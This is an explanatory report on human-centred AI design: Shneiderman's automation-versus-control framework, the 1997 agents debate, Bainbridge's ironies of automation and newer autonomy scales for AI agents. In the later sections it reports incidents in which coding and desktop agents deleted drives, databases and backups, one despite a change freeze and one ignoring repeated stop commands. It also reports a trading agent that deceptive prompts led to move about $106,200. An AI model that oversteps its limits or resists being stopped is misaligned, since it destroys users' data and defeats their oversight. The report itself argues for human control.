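# Human-centred AI: designing assistants that leave consequential decisions to people

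## What is human-centred AI?

Human-centred AI is the design philosophy that AI systems should extend what people can do, while people keep control of the goals and of the decisions that matter. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has set it out most fully, though its roots go back to the first years of interactive computing.

Human-centred AI means designing assistants that leave consequential decisions to people. For example, a client writes to a law firm to ask whether he can end a lease early. An AI system reads his letter and the lease and drafts a reply. The lawyer corrects the notice period, strikes out a sentence that promises too much, and sends the reply under her own name.

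This report is about assistants, which are AI systems that help a person with that person's own task by answering, drafting, recommending or acting. An agent is an assistant that uses software tools to carry out many steps without instructions for each one. The law firm's system would be an agent if it also found the lease in the firm's files, looked up the relevant cases, sent the reply and put the deadline in the calendar. Companies use the word "agent" more loosely. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed 102 products sold as "AI agents" and found that some operate other software for the user, some produce documents such as emails and websites, and some offer analysis and recommendations. A product that only writes an email may do no more than the lawyer's drafting assistant.

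A consequential decision is one whose errors are damaging or hard to undo, for the user or for others, such as a diagnosis, a court filing or a payment. Sending the letter is such a decision, since the client may give up his flat because of it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) places legal, medical and financial systems in a middle range, with higher stakes than film recommendations and spelling checkers but lower stakes than pacemakers and self-driving cars. An advantage he sees in this range is that there may be time to think about a recommendation, ask a colleague or investigate further before anyone acts on it.

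Automation is how much of the work the machine does without step-by-step human action. Human control is a person's power to set the goal, understand the state of the system, steer it, stop it and reverse what it did. In the law firm, the machine wrote nearly all the words, so automation was fairly high, but the lawyer could read, change or discard any of them. Her power to reverse things ended when she pressed "send". For a long time engineers assumed that more automation meant less human control, and much of the history of human-centred AI consists of challenges to that assumption.

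### Augmentation and the levels of automation

The journalist John Markoff recounts in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (2024) that computing split in the 1960s between people who wanted to expand the power of the human mind and people who worked to replace it. The effort to replace it kept the name artificial intelligence, while the effort to expand it became known as intelligence augmentation. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defines intelligence augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and find solutions. By this definition, success depends on what a person can do with the machine, not on what the machine can do alone.

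In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) had already proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. Shneiderman asked for something similar sixty years later. But Licklider also wrote of a "partnership" in which people and computers cooperate in making decisions. Shneiderman rejects that picture of the computer, and researchers in the augmentation tradition have never agreed on whether it is a partner or an instrument.

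Meanwhile, engineers needed a way to describe machines that did part of a job. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were working on remotely operated undersea vehicles, where divers' limits, slow communication and murky water made it attractive to hand some of the work to a computer. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), set out a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything without the computer's help. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The lawyer's drafting assistant is at about level 4. An agent that sends the letter once she clicks "approve" is at level 5, and one that sends it in ten minutes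 unless she objects is at level 6.

Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, but its inventors had never meant it to. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. That same year he, Parasuraman and Wickens added a refinement that suits assistants rather well, separating a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) that a designer can each automate to a different degree. A legal assistant, for example, might do almost all of the gathering and analysis but none of the choosing.

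Shneiderman objects that even with this refinement the scale is one-dimensional. Each step up moves control from the person to the machine, so full automation looks like the natural goal. The US Society of Automotive Engineers built its levels for self-driving cars on the same pattern, and Shneiderman admits that his own textbooks had repeated it.

### The debate of 1997

At two conferences in early 1997, Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. Their exchange, published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), covers most of what people disagree about today regarding assistants.

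Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, act in small, reversible steps, and see the result within about a tenth of a second. He showed a display that plotted the ages of some 4,700 young offenders against the days the authorities took to decide on a treatment plan for each. The rules allowed 25 days, but many cases took far longer. The researchers took some odd lines of points for a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of youths whom police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can spot in an instant. He also argued on moral grounds that people who can see and steer what happens are willing to take responsibility for it.

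Maes used "agent" to mean a program that learns a user's habits, takes the initiative, and keeps running while the user does something else. In Kasbah, one of her group's systems, a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold out on price until the end of two months. The agent then haggled on its own. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people have always delegated. She said she would want somebody else to repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. She granted that a person who never repairs a car never learns how, but thought this harmless as long as a mechanic is always available.

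Maes and Shneiderman came closer to agreement than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to understand what an agent does and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could work out of sight, as they do under a car's bonnet, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. They still differed over responsibility. Shneiderman held that describing agents as intelligent and autonomous encourages people to hold the computer responsible for failures that always trace back to a programmer or an operator. Maes agreed that users should be responsible for their agents, but thought this raised no problem that other software did not already have.

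At the second debate, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. The colleague did not know that the camera focused only on a small area in the centre, and almost all the photographs came out blurred. Shneiderman blamed himself for poor instruction, the colleague as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little feedback. The case is trivial, but it shows how delegation can spread responsibility over several people, none of whom intended the result.

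When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. Shneiderman answered that people in an emergency switch off automation whose behaviour they cannot predict. Maes had designed for untrained users and minor errors, and Shneiderman mostly for professionals with well-organised data. An assistant in a law firm falls between the two because it takes over loosely structured work, as Maes wanted, but its mistakes can do serious harm.

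Some of Shneiderman's forecasts have turned out to be wrong. He said that conversation in natural language had not succeeded as a way to use computers and that speech would remain limited to niche uses, but ordinary language is now the usual way to instruct an assistant. Maes was right that people would delegate, but her two conditions, understanding and control, have proved harder to meet. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on simple tasks. The participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed, but the agents' abilities did not match their expectations, and the products were designed as if users already trusted them, before giving users reason to.

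### Shneiderman's programme

By the end of the 2010s, institutions had adopted the phrase "human-centred AI"; Stanford University opened a research institute under that name in 2018. Shneiderman developed the idea into a programme. His *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Three Fresh Ideas* (2020) proposes a two-dimensional framework that treats automation and human control as separate quantities, a change of metaphor from machines as teammates to machines as powerful tools (he later used the word "supertool"), and a set of governance structures. His book "Human-Centered AI", published by Oxford University Press in February 2022, expands all three. Shneiderman's page on the book (2022) presents it as a third possibility beside the dreams and nightmares of popular culture, both of which put machines in charge.

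His later view has much in common with the one he held in 1997. In *Human Centered Artificial Intelligence*, an abstract at Stanford's institute, he asks designers of AI to build on the guidelines of direct manipulation: a visual display of the objects of interest, quick steps that users can reverse, and informative feedback for every action. But he changed his view of how much automation to put behind the display.

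The governance structures concern the organisations that build and run AI systems more than the design of any one assistant. Engineering teams should keep audit trails, like the flight recorders used in civil aviation, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. Managers should build a culture of safety, in which leaders are committed to safety, staff can report problems, and internal boards review what went wrong. External regulators, auditors, insurers and professional bodies should provide independent oversight. Audit trails matter most directly to an assistant's user, since nobody can reverse an action without a record of it. Shneiderman notes that after trading algorithms caused sudden financial market crashes, adequate logs often allowed market managers to repair the damage.

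In 2020 Shneiderman presented this as a proposal. He expected others to challenge and refine his ideas, and he left it to later research to validate them. He argued largely from cases such as lifts, cameras and aircraft accidents. These can show that designs with high automation and high human control exist, but not how often people use the control those designs offer.

A review on Ron Baecker's website, *Human-Centered AI* (2022), warmly recommends the book but describes the greatest remaining challenge as domains where human control may be absent or impossible. AI systems in those domains would still have to be fair, reliable and subject to human accountability.

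### A narrow and a broad sense

Writers now use "human-centred AI" in two senses. In the narrow sense, a person commands the tool. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), which applies the idea to specialists who compile technical vocabularies, describes AI as an instrument under human command and measures progress by how far it empowers human action. The paper also reverses the phrase "human in the loop", which refers to a system that cannot complete a step until a person has acted. It places the AI in the loop instead, as a supporting component of work that a person directs.

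In the broad sense, human-centred AI is any AI that serves human values and wellbeing. Xu (2026), in the opening handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, uses the term for AI that serves and empowers people without harming or replacing them. Xu's framework combines technology, human factors and ethics, and extends from the single user to organisations and society, so it includes privacy, fairness and sustainability. Current research on human oversight, which means monitoring, checking and correcting AI systems, often starts from a similarly broad definition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes systems that respect and support human values, needs and capacities, and its aims include the motivation and psychological wellbeing of the people who oversee them.

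The broad and narrow senses often agree, and Xu too insists that people keep ultimate authority. But a system that settled every tenant's dispute fairly and cheaply, without consulting anyone, might meet the broad standard and would fail the narrow one. The reverse is true of a tool that obeys its user perfectly while he cheats his tenants. The broad sense is difficult to test because it covers nearly everything anyone could want from AI. The narrow sense makes a definite claim about who decides, so this report uses "human-centred AI" in that sense from here on.

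### Automation bias and the irony of automation

A person with the power to decide can still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Xu lists this bias among the core problems of generative AI, whose fluent output can strongly influence how people think and decide.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the other difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, with skills that have faded because the machine normally does the work.

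Bainbridge called this an impossible task for several reasons. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. A computer may also weigh more factors, and faster, than anyone can follow, so the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that person's judgement can be relied on. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

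Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where trouble can develop in seconds. A lawyer can spend an afternoon checking a draft letter, so the problems of vigilance and sudden takeover are less serious for her. The problem of judging work better than she could have done herself does not depend on speed, and it grows as assistants improve. Bainbridge's conclusion about design still applies. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way to do the job.

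## How can an assistant be highly automated and still under human control?

Bainbridge was willing to accept a less efficient computer if a person could follow what it was doing. Shneiderman argues that a designer can often increase automation without reducing human control. His framework plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, and he finds familiar machines in all four corners.

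A phone camera belongs at the top right, with high automation and high human control. It sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for uneven light without instruction. The screen shows the picture the user would get by pressing the button, and if the camera has focused on a bush in front of someone, the user can touch the person on the screen to correct it. The autofocus camera that spoiled the photographs at the 1997 debate was lower on both. It did much less by itself, and it gave its user too little feedback to notice the mistake.

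An airbag is at the bottom right, with high automation and low control, because a crash leaves no time for a person to decide. Anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are there too. Shneiderman accepts such machines if engineers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use. He also puts routine, predictable tasks in this corner, such as changing gear in an automatic car. A piano is at the top left, with high control and low automation. People play it because they enjoy playing and getting better, so a machine that took over would defeat the purpose. The bottom left holds simple devices that do little and give people little to control, such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines.

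The top right, where automation and human control are both high, is therefore the goal "often, but not always". Shneiderman recommends it for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary, which describes much professional work. A computer can take over more as circumstances become standard. Lifts, for example, once needed a human operator but can now run automatically because lift shafts are much alike.

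### Too much automation and too much control

Shneiderman marks two danger regions, at the far right and the very top of his diagram. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI Infused Systems* (2022). "Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for this, since MCAS did only one job. It was dangerous because it acted with great force and the pilots did not know it existed.

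Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so engineers limit it with interlocks, which block an action when it would be dangerous. A breath-test device keeps a drunk driver from starting the car. A pilot can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. A self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F (about 315°C). Shneiderman blames the accidents that interlocks prevent on the design rather than the person, though he grants that a badly designed interlock is a nuisance, like a car that locks its doors too often.

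How much either danger matters depends on the stakes. Shneiderman places consequential applications between ordinary and life-critical ones. A mistake by an ordinary application usually does the user little harm, but small harms can add up across many people, as when malicious actors manipulate recommendation systems to spread hatred or influence elections. Google Flu Trends was a consequential application. It predicted outbreaks so that health officials could send resources where people needed them. It worked at first, but its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms and in how people used them, and Google withdrew it. Life-critical applications need rapid action and may do irreversible harm.

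An assistant can move from one tier to another within a minute. The same program may correct the spelling in a contract, suggest a new liability clause and, if it has access to email, send the contract.

### One task in four designs

Shneiderman uses pain medicine to illustrate all four combinations of low or high automation and low or high human control. Patient-controlled analgesia lets people regulate their own pain medicine after surgery, during severe cancer or in a hospice. The simplest alternative is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals, with low automation and low control. A more automated machine might choose the dose based on the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but the patient would still have little control, and no sensor measures how much pain the patient feels.

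Giving the patient a trigger to squeeze solves that problem, but a patient in pain may take too much, so the pump needs an interlock. This typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after each one and limits the total over one to four hours. A patient who squeezes continually can get at most six to ten doses an hour, and the overall limit may stop him sooner. This design combines high human control with low automation.

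In the design at the top right of Shneiderman's diagram, the patient still squeezes a trigger when he needs pain relief, which only he can judge, but sensors and machine learning set a dose to suit him and his disease. The pump displays the reasons for its limits, and staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records. The patient has less control in one respect than with the simple trigger, because the machine now sets how much medicine a squeeze delivers. Shneiderman places both designs in the upper half of the diagram, where human control is high.

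The same exercise works for an office assistant. Suppose that a company's lawyer receives a forty-page contract from a supplier. Here are four programs that she might have:

- Low automation, low control: the program attaches the company's standard terms to every contract that arrives, and the lawyer cannot alter them.
- Low automation, high control: a word processor searches and compares documents, while the lawyer reads every clause and writes every change.
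- High automation, low control: the program reads the contract, rewrites any clause it classes as risky, returns the result to the supplier and notifies the lawyer afterwards.
- High automation, high control: the program compares each clause with positions that the lawyer has set in advance, and shows every proposed change beside the original with a reason. She can accept a change, rewrite it, or alter the position behind it and run the comparison again. Nothing goes to the supplier until she sends it.

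A program that acts first and notifies the lawyer afterwards might be sensible for a routine order of printer paper, but it would be reckless for a contract that could bankrupt the company. Even a program that waits for the lawyer could use an interlock there, such as refusing to send anything that accepts unlimited liability until a second lawyer has agreed.

### The Prometheus principles

Shneiderman offers six interface rules, the Prometheus principles, for designs that combine high automation with high human control. He developed them from his older guidelines for direct manipulation and illustrates them with thermostats, dishwashers and lifts. An assistant that writes or acts needs more elaborate versions of all six.

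The first principle is a consistent interface through which users can form, express and revise their intent. A dishwasher's buttons do the same thing every day, but an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language may respond differently to the same words. This is because, as Xu notes, the output of AI systems is probabilistic and depends on context, whereas the output of conventional software is predictable. Designers can still provide consistency by making stop, undo and send fixed buttons, and by keeping the lawyer's standing instructions in a document that she can open and edit.

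The next feature is a continuous visual display of the objects and actions of interest. A writing assistant would show the text with every change marked, and an agent would show the files, accounts and messages it is about to act on. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing, until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

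Actions should also be rapid, incremental and reversible. The lawyer should be able to undo one change to a contract without losing the other thirty. An agent can work on a copy, move files to a bin and leave emails in a drafts folder for a while. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear the cache of a single project, but it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the data largely failed. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending a letter to the other side in a lawsuit, the designer can only make sure that a person decides beforehand.

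The fourth principle is to acknowledge each user action with informative feedback. If the lawyer types "never accept automatic renewal", the assistant should show how it has interpreted the rule and which clauses the rule affects. Feedback also helps users catch commands they never meant to give. In Portland, Oregon, an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple had no signal that this had happened and found out from the employee.

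Progress indicators show the status of a job under way. A lift needs to show only a floor number, but an agent that works for an hour should show which step it has reached, what it plans next and what it has queued to send. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

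Finally, a completion report confirms that the job is done. For a contract, the lawyer needs to know which clauses the assistant changed, which it compared and left alone, and which pages it could not read, because she has to read those pages herself. A bare "review complete" message is almost useless to her because it leaves out these details.

Shneiderman acknowledges that applying these principles usually involves trade-offs and requires testing. An agent that displayed every file it opened would meet the demand for visibility but make the one important deletion easy to miss.

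### Data cleaning and translation

Most of Shneiderman's examples are appliances, whose users have simple goals, such as a certain temperature or floor. But professionals often discover what they want while they work, so they cannot express it by setting a dial. The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer has spent years building software for such professionals, and Shneiderman credits him with breaking new ground.

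In *Agency plus Automation*, Heer (2019) argues that the long preoccupation with full automation has led researchers to neglect designs in which computers enrich intellectual work. He proposes a "shared representation", a description of the task that a person can read and edit and an algorithm can use to make suggestions.

Heer's data-cleaning program Wrangler describes the work as a list of steps for transforming a table. The user begins an action on the data, the program predicts which transformations the user may want and previews the results, and the user picks one. The program then adds the step to a script that can run again on other data. In the lecture slides *Agency + Automation*, Heer (2021) reports that Wrangler reduced the time people needed to specify the work. The suggestions helped most with tasks that people found hard, such as reshaping tables, while people did better at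 writing arbitrary formulas. Users liked suggestions that followed an action they had started, but they often ignored unprompted ones and kept the initiative.

Users of a later version, Proactive Wrangler, had another reason to ignore suggestions. They could not tell what a suggestion would do, so they often passed over one and then performed the same transformation by hand. *Amplifying Domain Expertise in Clinical Data Pipelines*, a review of tools for medical data, recommends previews of the changes as one remedy. These users were free to accept or refuse suggestions, but they got little benefit from the automation because they did not know what they were refusing.

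Heer and his collaborators ran experiments with professional translators who worked between English and Arabic, French or German on software, medical and news texts. Translators who corrected a complete machine translation worked faster and produced better translations than those who worked unaided. The researchers also built an interactive system that suggested the next phrase as the translator typed and revised its suggestions after each choice. Translators using this system were slightly slower than those correcting a finished translation, but they produced better translations and entered over 99% of the characters through its aids.

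Measured by the share of characters the machine supplied, the work was almost fully automated, yet a person chose or rejected every phrase. This is one of the best examples from professional work of high automation with high control, but it is imperfect. One translator complained that the machine interfered with their own process by "putting words in [my] head", so its suggestions had shaped the choice before the translator made it. A user of Voyager, Heer's program for exploring data through recommended charts, likewise praised the recommendations but worried about starting to think less. Heer concludes that researchers should evaluate such tools not only on quality and productivity but also on whether people direct the work or passively accept what appears.

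Heer takes his design problem from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that once people and machines share the work, the decisive question is which region is best on the continuum of possible divisions of labour. Shneiderman wants designers to stop thinking of the division as a single line of this kind.

### Are the two axes independent?

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes the framework as two independent axes, and Shneiderman speaks of "decoupling" them. The camera and the lift show that a machine can combine high automation with high human control, which is a weaker claim than independence. If the axes were strictly independent, knowing how automated a system is would reveal nothing about how much control its user has, and a designer could always raise one without lowering the other.

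The answer depends on what "control" means. If it means influence over each step, automation and control trade off exactly as the old ten-level scale implied. Suppose that reviewing a contract takes 200 choices and the program makes 180 of them without asking. Then 90% of the choices are automated and the lawyer makes the other 10%, and no interface can raise both shares at once.

Control can also mean authority, the power to set the goal, stop the work and reverse it. Authority can stay high as automation grows, even though the person's step-by-step influence falls. The lawyer can decide which terms the company will accept, halt the review and throw away the result, whether the program made 20 of the choices or 180.

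Shneiderman's vertical axis mixes these two meanings. He places both a pianist and a lift passenger high on it, though the pianist influences every note and the passenger chooses only the floor, not the speed, the route or which lift arrives. The patient using the pain pump keeps authority over when to ask for relief but loses influence over the dose.

A defender of the framework could reply that the number of choices is not fixed. Phone cameras took over the choice of aperture, but they also let ordinary users pick a filter, switch to slow motion or correct the brightness afterwards. Surgical robots let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. A person may hand over many small choices and gain some bigger ones, and I think the gain is real whenever the new choices matter more to the person than the old ones did. But the person still loses the choices the machine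 has taken over, and in a contract one of those may be the wording that a judge later has to interpret.

People can also have formal authority over an assistant but be unable to exercise it, because doing so requires time, information and a way to undo the assistant's actions. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. An agent built on the OpenClaw software began mass-deleting a user's emails and did not stop despite repeated commands. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's database even though he had explicitly frozen all changes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that a trader's authority over trading algorithms is meaningless if they can destabilise a market before the trader can react. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to interrupt AI agents, concentrates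 on systems with at most an occasional human overseer, because they are the hardest to stop.

More automation makes human authority harder to keep but does not necessarily reduce it, and less automation does not guarantee it. Wang and colleagues classed 453 of their incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each of the system's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred in both groups. In 81 incidents, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system, and 45 of those were at low autonomy. In one, a German man's Alexa started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and the police eventually went in and unplugged it. The counts cover only reported failures, so they cannot show which kind of system fails more often. But they do support Shneiderman's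 basic claim that reducing automation does not by itself give the user control.

The same researchers found that as autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct a system while it works and depend more on limits they set beforehand or on stopping it afterwards. Human control then depends on whether the limits hold and the stop button works.

### Criticism and the missing measure

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have mostly welcomed the framework but doubt that it is complete. The reviewer in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) takes it to recommend as much automation as is compatible with the highest level of human supervision. This is more cautious than claiming that automation and control are independent, because it implies that beyond some point more automation would reduce control. It is also more useful to a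 designer, who can add automation until supervision begins to get worse. The reviewer would have liked the book to cite more of the recent research on how people supervise machines.

Pacailler, Yahoodik and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Beyond a Two-Dimensional Framework*, object that the framework leaves out the situation, the limits of attention and the differences between users. Older antivirus programs gave users more control by asking them what to do about every virus, but this reduced security because people who knew nothing about the subject often could not answer correctly. Modern programs quarantine the file themselves.

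On attention, Pacailler and colleagues cite the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco, where the pilot had the authority to act but did not realise on the approach that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling the airspeed. They add that much of the research on automation concerns trained professionals, whereas ordinary users may lack the knowledge and interest to control what they use. In one survey, 83% of drivers could not predict how adaptive cruise control would behave in a particular situation. Pacailler and colleagues would replace the fixed position on a diagram with a loop, in which the user watches how the automation performs and adjusts how much of it to use.

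Their objection about attention is the most serious because it applies even to Shneiderman's best designs. A control centre or a running display gives people control only if they look at it. The antivirus example is less damaging. Shneiderman already accepts that some tasks suit high automation with little human control, and a user who can release a file from quarantine can still overrule the software.

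A more basic difficulty is that nobody can say exactly where a system belongs on the diagram. Shneiderman describes spelling checkers as carefully designed to preserve the user's control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* gives a word processor with a spelling checker as an example of low control. Without an agreed measure, neither placement is wrong. Shneiderman admits this, and lists objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to diverse tasks, as an important direction for research. Until such measures exist, designers can use the framework to come up with ideas, but not to prove that one product gives its users more control than another.

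A single product can combine features with different levels of automation and human control. A car holds its cabin at a set temperature but leaves the seat and mirrors to the driver. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023), a review that sorts educational software into the four quadrants, notes that one system can mix features in this way. The National Academies paper advises letting people decide how much control they want for each task. For an assistant, it therefore makes sense to place each function, such as drafting or sending, on the diagram separately.

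### Levels of autonomy for agents

When companies began to sell agents, researchers went back to rating them on a single scale. The best-known attempt is *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role. Its running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

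| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises and completes code on request | Plan the whole job and make the judgements |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and the results, or take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, request changes and pause, but perhaps not edit or take over |
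| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions and works around obstacles | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The last column shrinks from top to bottom, so this scale again treats more automation as less human control. But Feng and colleagues avoid an error that older scales encouraged by treating autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A higher level does not necessarily mean a better product, because a very capable agent can work at level 1 if it has to consult its user before every action, and a simple one can run at level 5 on an easy task.

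They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can use the web, files and email but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), on designing agents for regulated industries, builds on these two dimensions. This brings back a second axis, but it measures what the agent's tools let it do, whereas Shneiderman's measured how much control the person has.

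Other scales exist, but they use some of the same terms differently. In one scale from the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, while for Feng and colleagues it is the user's role at level 3. The Human Agency Scale by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University, records how much human involvement workers would like in each of their tasks. A single scale is popular partly because organisations can attach rules to its levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to sort a company's own agents by risk, and requires stricter governance at higher levels.

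Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a target success rate, they let a user approve or reject actions, then let the user give advice, and so on until it reaches the target. The agent's level corresponds to the least involvement it needed. This is closer to an objective measure than anything in Shneiderman's framework, but it measures how much the agent needs people, whether because of its design or its incompetence. It does not measure whether the user could have stopped the agent or undone what it did.

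*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels of autonomy to 30 widely used agents, using what their developers had made public by the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. A single chat product could run at level 1 in ordinary conversation and at levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode. Business platforms were at level 1 or 2 while an employee was setting up an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running.

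Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four could run autonomously but had no documented way to do this, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so an undocumented stop button may exist. But the definition of level 5 includes an emergency off-switch, so a buyer who relied on the level alone would assume there was one.

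The five levels measure how often a person takes part in the work, while Shneiderman's vertical axis, if it stands for authority, measures what the person can accomplish by taking part. For example, two contract agents could both ask the lawyer to approve each finished contract, which would put them both at level 4. One sends the contract as soon as she approves it. The other holds it until the evening, lists what it changed and lets her withdraw it. Only the second agent lets her correct a mistake she notices later that afternoon.

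## Is the assistant a tool or a teammate?

How much an assistant lets its user see and undo depends partly on what its designers think they are building. They tend to give it a name, a voice and good manners if they imagine a colleague, and dials and a stop button if they imagine an instrument. Shneiderman thinks the colleague metaphor has misled designers for decades. His book sets out four pairs of metaphors, and in each he rejects a machine that resembles a person or runs on its own in favour of equipment that someone operates.

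### The four pairs of metaphors

The most important pair for assistants is the intelligent agent and the supertool. The reviewer for HFES, the human factors society, describes an intelligent agent as software that thinks like a person, and a supertool as powerful automation that complements and enhances what its user can do. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book, Shneiderman gives the Bloomberg Terminal as an example of a supertool. More than 300,000 people in finance pay $20,000 a year for it. Its windows stay side by side where the user put them, and a click in one brings up related information in the others. An agent can also be a supertool, provided its user can follow and redirect its work.

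The teammate and the tele-bot come from robotics. A robot teammate is supposed to behave as much like a cooperative person as possible. A tele-bot is a machine that someone operates from a distance, even if it does a lot automatically. A drone can hover or fly home without help, but its operator chooses the route. Dozens of people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory run the Mars rovers, which have sensors for detecting and avoiding obstacles. The company behind the da Vinci surgical robot says that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the surgery.

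Assured autonomy means establishing beforehand that a machine can be trusted to work alone. Shneiderman prefers a control centre like the one for the hospital's pain pumps. A company with many office agents could build a similar one, with a screen that shows each agent's current task and lets staff stop one agent without stopping the rest.

The last pair is the social robot and the active appliance, such as a thermostat or a rice cooker. In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman considers older people who need help after dinner. A robot could clear the table, carry the plates to the dishwasher and bring them back when asked. He would prefer a small dishwasher built into the table or placed beside it, so people could slide the plates in themselves. He accepts that social robots can entertain and might keep older people company.

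The pairs overlap a good deal, and Shneiderman does not apply them to everyone. He says users should "feel fine" about describing their computers as teammates. He also thinks it is worthwhile for scientists to study how to make a computer behave like a person. But he thinks it is a mistake to carry the lessons of that research into products, whose users may be better served by something comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

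### Why Shneiderman prefers equipment

Much of the support for human-like design comes from Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose experiments showed that people respond socially to human-like computers. Shneiderman calls it "Nass's fallacy" to infer that designers should therefore make computers human-like. The experiments did not test whether a less human design would have helped people more. Nass later wrote, with Victoria Groom, that robots fail as teammates because the word "teammate" leads people to expect human-level ability, and they react badly when they do not get it.

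Groom and Nass's argument depends on the machine falling short, so it weakens as machines improve. An assistant that drafts a letter about a lease as well as a junior lawyer would not disappoint anyone in that respect. Shneiderman's other reasons depend less on how capable the machine is.
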